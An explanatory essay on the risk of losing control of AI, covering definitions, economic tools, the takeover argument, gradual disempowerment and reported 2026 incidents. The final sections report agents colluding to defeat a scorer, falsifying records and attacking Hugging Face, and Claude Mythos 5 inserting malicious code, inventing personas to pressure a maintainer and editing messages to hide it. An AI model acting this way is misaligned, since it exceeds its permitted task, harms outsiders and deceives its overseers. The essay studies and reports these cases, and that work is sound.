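# The risk of losing control of AI, and how economists and regulators assess it

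## What losing control of AI means, and the economic terms used to assess it

Loss of control of artificial intelligence means that AI systems act outside anyone's effective control, with no clear way to regain it. Samuel Butler raised this worry in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener took it up in the early decades of computing. Some researchers now think that losing control could lead to human extinction. Others find that implausible because they believe either that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Economists have begun to weigh the danger against how much AI could raise incomes and lengthen lives, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have written the term "loss of control" into their rules.

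There is no agreed definition of losing control of AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public information, quotes a policy practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date". Under the loosest definition, a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails counts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses a much narrower definition. It reserves the term for cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

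### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

When a criminal uses a chatbot to run a scam or break into a company network, the user intends the harm and the AI does what the user wants, so nobody has lost control of it. Bengio and colleagues call this malicious use and treat it separately from malfunctions, where the system does something nobody asked for.

Most malfunctions are failures of reliability. For example, a model cites a court case that does not exist, or a coding agent introduces a bug. These failures can harm people, but someone can still correct the output or switch the system off. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer do so. The usually suspected cause is misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. To keep pursuing those goals, a misaligned system might give false information, hide what it has done or resist shutdown.

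Misuse and loss of control can overlap. A person could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe such systems deserve fewer restrictions. This starts as misuse and becomes loss of control once the person can no longer stop the system.

Writers also disagree about whether loss of control requires an AI system to do anything hostile. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight, and set aside the passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, draws a similar line between adversarial and accidental cases. The accidental cases include many AI agents competing for energy, or for cash in financial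 markets, faster than any human can step in. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, expects control to be lost gradually rather than suddenly.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes the narrower standpoint of the company that built the model. It defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A merely erratic system would meet that definition, so the paper restricts its review of the evidence to systems that seek power.

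### Degrees of loss

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, in 2025, used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which the Singapore document still uses. The 2026 wording, "extremely costly or impossible", changes the test from whether there is a clear way to regain control to how costly doing so would be. If the only way to stop a system were to shut down a continent's power supply, the path would be clear, but the case would still count as a loss of control under the 2026 wording.

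Gruetzemacher builds on that distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery. Governments need plans for containing the system in the first case, but no response plan helps in the second, where the only useful work is to harden infrastructure beforehand so that the situation cannot arise. A permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, since humanity might survive at the margins of a world it no longer runs.

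The most detailed attempt to grade the outcomes comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They read 130 works on the future of AI and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or consensus definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of the 40 were concrete enough for the team to put a dollar figure on the outcome. They then graded the 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun), and proposed three degrees:

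- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss is $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of $1 billion, the minimum cost at which a 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The upper line is existential catastrophe, and its dollar value is only illustrative.

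| Degree | Outcome in the scenario | Estimated loss | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | Average of total world wealth and an older estimate of the cost of extinction |
| Bounded | Engineered pandemic with mass deaths | $120 trillion | 25–35% of humanity dies, at $50,000 a life |
| Bounded | Decades of economic dislocation after people shut down a runaway production system | $16.7 trillion | Fall in world output in the Great Depression |
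| Bounded | Biological weapons that terrorists release with an AI system's help | $14.4 trillion | Cost of Covid-19 |
| Bounded | Security AI locks administrators out of US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country |
| Bounded | AI-directed forces set off skirmishes in Southeast Asia | $5.5 trillion | Estimates for a conflict over Taiwan |
| Bounded | AI systems that manage power grids impose blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 5–15% of US and EU electricity demand unmet for three months |
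| Bounded | Email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Medical costs if one more US adult in 100 has an anxiety disorder |
| Bounded | AI system hacks banks and bribes or harasses its overseers | $3 billion | "Billions of dollars" stolen |
| Deviation | None of the 12 | under $1.4 billion | |

Eight scenarios are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation. Costs within the bounded group vary by a factor of 40,000. The group includes the death of a quarter to a third of humanity, which counts as bounded because the survivors could eventually contain the harm.

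Stix and colleagues grade the scenarios on two dimensions, but they had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both. All 12 points therefore lie on a single line, and the chart in effect ranks the scenarios by cost. The team considers the two measures nearly equivalent for these cases and concedes that money may not be the perfect proxy. The email assistant, for example, does lasting harm because nobody notices for years, yet its makers could withdraw it at any time, and it would hardly meet the wording of the 2026 Safety Report.

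The team infers from the empty bottom row that the term should not cover small failures, such as a coding agent that deletes a database against instructions. That inference seems weak insofar as it rests on the count, since people who write about the long-run dangers of AI have little reason to describe small accidents. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a better, practical case for the distinction, arguing that a single label for all failures encourages people to overreact to minor ones and prepare too little for serious ones.

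### What there is to lose

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write at length about losing control seldom say what control is, which leaves it unclear what anyone would lose. Most definitions concern control over the AI system, but Chin and colleagues think that people care more about control over their own affairs, such as having a reliable food supply, working courts and a decent life.

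They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them when the outcome is not already certain. Wanting the sun to rise does not give anyone control of the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a person who wins a lottery once does not control it, because they could not win reliably. Control has four requirements, which their running example of a delivery company can illustrate.

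1. The company must be able to set goals and change them, for instance when bad weather closes a road.
2. It needs a working control loop: it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then looks again.
3. It needs what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to cope with whatever its surroundings produce. A firm with too few trucks fails here, however well it plans.
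4. The goals of its parts must fit its own. A driver who steals the parcels is in control of the truck, but the company has lost control of the delivery.

The thieving driver also shows why Chin and colleagues treat control as relative. One has to say who holds it and at what level, because a company can lose a delivery and keep its business, and one party's loss may be another's gain. A party can also lose control without another gaining it. If a flood of AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts, for example, judges lose control of their work but no AI system gains any. The payments company Klarna is a milder example. It replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant that handled routine questions quickly, but went back to hiring people after finding that service on unusual cases had deteriorated.

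Arguments about AI often skip the step from losing control of an AI system to losing control of the things people need. This account helps most with that step because it treats the two as different events, so anyone who claims that one leads to the other needs to explain how. However, its definition is so broad that people have been losing control for as long as they have had goals, and it covers both Klarna's trouble and human extinction. Chin and colleagues also leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to context, so their framework sets no threshold of seriousness. It can help an investigator find where control failed, but judging how much the failure matters still requires something like Apollo's scale of severity.

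### The economic terms

Economists ask how much risk is worth taking for a given gain in wealth or health. Regulators look for requirements they can impose on companies, check from outside and enforce, because a legal limit on risk is of little use if nobody can measure that risk.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. In an invented example, launching a new model would earn a company $1 billion but carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the launch would leave the world worse off on average. But the owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If that is $500 billion, their expected loss is $500 million, so they gain $500 million on average while everyone else bears an expected loss of $9.5 billion. If the model instead leads to cheap new medicines, patients may gain far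 more than the company earns, and a company that looks only at its profits would then be too cautious.

The 1-in-1,000 chance in that example comes once, at launch, but many dangers last as long as a technology is in use. Economists describe these with a *hazard rate*, the chance per month or year that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of avoiding disaster for a period of length t is e^(−λt). At 1% a month, the chance of disaster within a year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. It is less than 12% because each month's 1% applies only if disaster has not already happened. Over ten years, the same rate gives about 70%, and if it never falls, disaster eventually becomes practically certain. If the rate instead halves at the end of each year, the total chance over all time is only about 21%. The long-run risk therefore depends heavily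 on whether the danger fades as people learn to manage it.

To compare deaths with money, governments use the *value of a statistical life*, which is the total people pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. It is not a price on any particular person's life. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they pay $10 million in total and prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, roughly the figure used in US policy.

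The dollar value assigned to a life makes a large difference to the table above. For the mass pandemic, Stix and colleagues used $50,000 a life, a figure from the legal scholar Richard Posner that is a two-hundredth of the US figure of $10 million. At $10 million a life, 55 million deaths would come to $550 trillion, the top of their scale. But the US figure describes what people give up for small reductions in risk, and it cannot simply be multiplied when the risk is large or everyone shares it. World wealth, at the $487 trillion the team used, is about $61,000 a head, so humanity could not pay $10 million per person to save itself.

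*Discounting* means giving a benefit or a loss less weight the later it comes. The reasons for doing so are that people are impatient and that later generations will probably be richer and so gain less from an extra dollar. The choice of discount rate somewhat changes the assessment of most public projects, but it can decide the assessment of extinction risk, because nearly all the lives at stake are in the future. With heavy discounting, the loss counted is mainly the deaths of people now alive, while a rate near zero also gives nearly full weight to every generation that would have followed.

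*Risk aversion*, which economists write as γ, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is low, vastly higher incomes would make the world much better than it is now, which may justify some danger. If γ is high, people in rich countries already have most of the benefit money can bring, and even enormous wealth would do little to make up for a modest chance of losing everything.

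## The argument that advanced AI could escape human control

Weighing wealth against the chance of losing everything only matters if the loss could really happen. The case that it could goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), developed the modern argument, which has five premises:

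1. AI systems will outperform people at most of the tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy, persuasion and hacking.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals their developers intend.
3. Most goals make it useful to keep operating and to gain resources.
4. People may fail to notice or correct a system with the wrong goals in time.
5. The result could be irreversible.

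The conclusion depends on all five premises, so moderate disagreement about each one becomes large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the conclusion about a 33% chance, while someone who gives each 50% would give it about 3%.

### The premises, one by one

Russell supports the first premise with a comparison to gorillas, whose survival depends on human decisions even though gorillas are much stronger. Humans gained that power by planning, inventing and cooperating better. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that AI could gain similar power over humans. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that learning and tools, rather than biology, limit how well people do most tasks. A better AI system is one more tool, so it also makes its users more capable. Some tasks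 also have limits that no intelligence could overcome. For example, the atmosphere is too chaotic for anyone or anything to forecast the weather precisely a year ahead.

Theoretical limits on ability matter less in a contest, though. An AI system attacking a computer network only has to beat the defenders. A person with an AI tool will beat an AI system working alone only while the benefit of the person's judgment outweighs the delay it causes.

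To support the second premise, Russell uses the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. If developers omit something people care about from an objective, a system that pursues the objective hard enough may sacrifice what they omitted. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the objective is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which in training had earned the same reward as reaching the coin.

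Critics usually object that today's models learn from human writing and understand instructions far better than Midas's wish was understood. Bostrom replies that a system can know what its makers meant and still pursue something else. Good behaviour in tests does not rule this out, since a system with the wrong goals might also behave well when it expected people to be watching. Companies have made models more helpful and obedient, but it is hard to tell how well this carries over to situations that training did not cover.

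The third premise concerns what Bostrom calls instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any final goal. Russell gives the example of a robot that is told to fetch coffee and cannot do so if someone switches it off. Simple arithmetic shows why this might generalise. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, staying on allows 99 others, and each goal is a random ranking of all 100. Shutdown then ranks first for only one goal in 100. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

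In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow shows that if an AI's goals were chosen at random, they would favour preserving those goals and keeping options open. Gallow finds no general tendency to gather resources, so the result is weaker than Bostrom claimed. Training also does not pick goals at random. Companies train agents to finish long tasks despite obstacles, which is a more practical reason to expect persistence.

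Russell also proposed a solution. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two co-authors, considers a robot that does not know how much a person would value its next action. If that value is U and shutdown is worth zero, acting at once is worth E[U] on average. If the robot instead lets a well-informed person decide, the person allows the action only when U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than E[U] or zero, and the robot gains by leaving its off switch alone. The result depends on the robot remaining uncertain and the person judging well, and nobody has shown how to build such uncertainty reliably into a frontier model.

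On the fourth premise, Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once people can no longer correct it. One objection is that weaker systems will make the same mistakes first, so developers will have time to learn from them. This holds if early failures resemble later ones and developers act on them, which competition may discourage. It also helps if people can understand the safety checks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight.

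*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell and many co-authors, gives the fullest short statement of the last premise. They warn that a system with undesirable goals could copy itself across servers around the world, win people's trust and influence decision-makers. Such a system would still need chips and electricity, which people supply for now. This seems a good reason to doubt that today's systems could survive without humanity. It is a weaker reason to expect people to regain control quickly, because they may hesitate to cut off a system that their banks and hospitals rely on, and better robots would reduce its dependence on human workers.

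### AI that does AI research

The time people have to correct an AI system depends partly on how soon its successor arrives. If AI takes over the work of improving AI, the step from systems that people can check to systems they cannot might take months instead of years. AI already does some of this work. In May 2026 Anthropic claimed that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. Salvaggio (2026) cites the figure in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* but calls self-improving AI a speculative concept.

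The best outside evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

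Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling would imply a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. The calculation has three steps:

1. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If the two once contributed equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress must have tripled to double the total. If algorithms once contributed two-thirds, it must have risen 2.5-fold. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
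2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. A 2- to 3-fold gain then needs 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra's rough figure is 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. That agreement is interesting, but self-reports are weak evidence, and the second step assumes a particular formula.

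Whether the process accelerates depends on how much extra research labour speeds up progress and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In a model of research that the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s, these are the exponents λ and β in the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g = θ·L^λ·A^(−β), where A is the efficiency reached so far, L is research labour and θ is a constant. If AI does the research, and better algorithms let the same chips supply proportionally more research labour, L grows in step with A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate then rises if λ is larger than β and falls if it is smaller. With the square-root rule in Cotra's second step, λ is one half, so an explosion without more chips requires β to be below one half.

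Other bottlenecks could limit progress sooner. Kwa, also at METR, considers a case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work took half of researchers' time, even instant and free code could at most double their output. Narayanan expects a similar limit throughout AI research, arguing in a September 2026 note that companies can hand AI whatever they can specify as a task, while people keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

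METR's evidence does not settle which of these views is right. Its estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR on the central point. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and even a rate of 1.4 would matter if it compounded.

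Faster research shortens the time for correction only if oversight falls behind. AI could also speed up the testing of models, and a company could spend the time it saves on checking them. The danger is greatest if AI speeds up work with measurable results, such as benchmark scores, much more than it speeds up judgments about whether a system is trustworthy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

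### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control even if no AI system hides its goals or resists shutdown. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies and governments work tolerably well for people partly because they depend on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to labour for more than a century. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and they usually have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that do not.

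Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. A government that collects its revenue from AI companies and polices its streets with machines has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft, carry out and interpret laws. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of control, in which people live well but have little say in decisions, from an absolute loss, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. They believe an absolute loss could end in human extinction.

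This route hardly depends on the second and third premises, because each system may do just what its owner wants. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, make the same point about engineering, where every component can work as designed while the whole becomes unsafe. Making individual AI systems obedient would therefore not be enough to prevent loss of control by this route.

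Economists find the slow route easier to model because replacing labour with machines is standard economics. A model of sudden takeover would need some account of a machine's hidden goals, so growth models usually assume a hazard rate instead. In the growth model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the main quantity is σ, which measures how easily AI substitutes for labour. If σ is above 1, more AI lowers the share of income that goes to workers. Wages fall only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the exponent on ordinary capital such as buildings. At the common value of one third, that threshold is 3, so for any σ between 1 and 3, more AI raises wages while reducing workers' share of income.

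A hypothetical example shows how far the two can diverge. It assumes σ = 2 and α = 1/3, holds the number of workers and the stock of ordinary capital fixed, and starts with labour receiving 60% of income.

| AI input, relative to the start | Output | Average wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 24 | 2.2 | 5.5% |

In the last row, workers earn more than twice what they did before, yet the economy hardly depends on them, so someone who looked only at wages would see no problem.

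The model does not cover whether people would then lose political power. They might own the AI companies or live on redistributed profits, but both depend on a government that continues to protect their claims. The nearest evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive, but it exaggerates when it claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those countries better fit the relative kind of loss, since many citizens live comfortably and have little say in government. They are at best a partial guide, because they still need people to run the oil industry and the police.

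Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas in the past people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed their course. Jedlička expects serious conflict well before AI is powerful enough to run everything, because people will react to what they think is coming. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that companies would use their growing wealth to turn policy and public opinion in favour of replacing people. The objection gives reason to think a smooth slide is less likely, but it does not show that the opposition would win. Strikes work best while employers still need workers, so the opposition's chances depend heavily on how early people react.

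### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the timetable behind both routes in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI with electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can shape rather than a separate species that may outgrow them, not because they think it is unimportant.

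Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide AI's progress into four stages: better models, useful products, early adoption and the reorganisation of work. The last stage takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners first used it as a direct replacement for steam power and gained little. It took about 40 years to redesign factories around it, with new layouts, new training and new labour laws. Narayanan expects AI to follow a similar course, which would give governments time to respond.

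Reliability is one reason for the delay. A score of 70% could mean that an agent always succeeds at 70% of tasks, which is useful, or that it fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which often is not. Narayanan's team tested models released by three leading companies over roughly two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. In software engineering, another obstacle is that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work, and AI has done little to shorten the rest. Narayanan also notes that the number of radiologists has grown since Hinton predicted their disappearance.

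Progress in 2026 has weakened Narayanan's view of what AI can do more than his view of how it spreads. In July he judged that language models were nowhere close to the famous leaps of scientific creativity that connect unrelated fields. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had produced new results on decades-old problems, and that an unreleased version of Claude had made a major improvement on earlier work towards the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answer, and Narayanan expected AI to do best at such tasks. But he also called creativity the epitome of a task that nobody can verify, and AI now seems able to show a good deal of it on problems that can be checked.

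None of this shows that hospitals or law firms will reorganise quickly. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the opposing view into separate claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. The evidence from mathematics and from Anthropic bears mainly on the first claim.

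Slow diffusion offers less protection against a danger that begins inside an AI company. A developer can use a new model for its own research on the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers, regulators or labour laws. Narayanan largely accepts this. He limits his framework to the period before some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, and regards the human bottleneck in research as a safeguard worth keeping. He thinks the balance between human and machine agency could break if AI built its successors without people, and he would rather regulate that fully closed loop than the amount of computing power a company uses. He and those who fear a takeover therefore disagree more about how close the danger is than about what would be dangerous.

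Some economists object that the argument has not been formally modeled. Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast *EconTalk* in 2023 that about 20 years of serious discussion had not produced a single model of how AI would cause extinction. Climate scientists and epidemiologists, by contrast, publish models that others can test against data. Parts of such a model now exist for AI, including Turner's theorems, the off-switch game and Jones's equation applied to AI research, but nobody has combined them into a model of how a training run could lead to disaster. The lack of a complete model is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero.

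### Which premises evidence can settle

The first premise is the easiest to test, because researchers can compare AI systems with people task by task. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this testing is getting harder. Evidence can also settle much of the third premise for a particular system. Researchers can give an agent a chance to avoid shutdown or gain extra access and see what it does, although the result may not hold for its successors.

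On the second premise, one clear case of a model pursuing an unintended goal shows that training can fail, but passing tests doesn't show that training succeeded if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Developers can partly test the fourth premise by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking a separate team to find it, but this only measures how well people detect faults they know how to create.

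The fifth premise remains a judgment because nobody can test it and recover from a bad result. The political half of gradual disempowerment also remains a judgment. Statisticians can track labour's share of income and the sources of tax revenue, but they do not yet have an example of a country that has stopped needing its people.

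## What AI systems have done in tests and incidents

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that current AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working alone for long periods. It added that models had become better at telling a test from real use. That spring, Anthropic similarly judged the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions by its Claude Mythos Preview model to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

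Over the following summer, AI agents broke into an outside company's servers, entered Australian government systems and tried to slip malicious code into public software. None of these incidents was a loss of control as the Safety Report defines it, because the agents could be stopped without extreme cost. But the incidents provide evidence on several premises that had rested mostly on theory and small experiments.

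### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts.

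OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to join the attack.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified weakness. The trouble began when agents got stuck on these tasks and looked for ways to cheat. According to a summary by the Redwood investigator Greenblatt (2026), they worked out within four hours how to produce the right flag for any task. They held back from using this method because they expected the automatic scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. Much of their work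 over the next three days went into defeating this check, but OpenAI had not set one up, so the flags would probably have passed.

That work was surprisingly well organised. One agent acted as coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents ruined their own chance of passing to run experiments that others could learn from, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. METR thinks the group achieved results that no single agent of similar ability could have, although the agents never found the general method they wanted for fooling the scorer.

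The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs. On 11 July they ran their own code on the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. The attack faded the next day, when a large batch of runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators. METR does not know why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the agents' remaining access on 13 July.

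METR infers the agents' motive from their chain of thought, the notes a model writes as it works. In these notes the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but said they were joining to help their peers and the shared research. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to cooperate with other agents in some settings, which might explain how readily they joined.

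At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries METR found were small, obvious trials, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. In their notes on these entries, the agents wrote about deceiving the scorer but didn't mention deceiving people.

About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public, but OpenAI had turned off its cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) for the evaluation. METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the actions.

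It is less clear how much harm the agents did, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach from METR's review. The agents gained enough access to move between Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI also reports that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, after they had been cut off from Hugging Face and after the period METR examined. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

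METR's numbers seem more reliable than its account of motives. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the analysis. They noticed that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the British test

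Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found something similar in its own research environment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated company network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and counted 19 actions against real people or organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

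In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, apparently as a route to the data. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and invented several people to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

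AISI had left internet access on and turned off the models' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring caught it on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it regards several cases as close calls because avoiding harm depended on people being alert. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, the environment that separates a test from AISI's other systems.

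A fault in the test partly explains this behaviour. In some runs, the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, much like the impossible tasks at OpenAI. But it also occurred in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as simulated characters. If that was an honest mistake, evidence that they were real should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run from just before the malicious code went in, using simulated tools so that nothing reached the internet. Between replays, they varied the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

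After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays. A lack of information therefore cannot fully explain the attacks.

Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the task continue. For example, the model took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI system, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The most likely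 cause is a strong drive to finish the task, but the team had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

The same team then built 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason the model gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
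| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |

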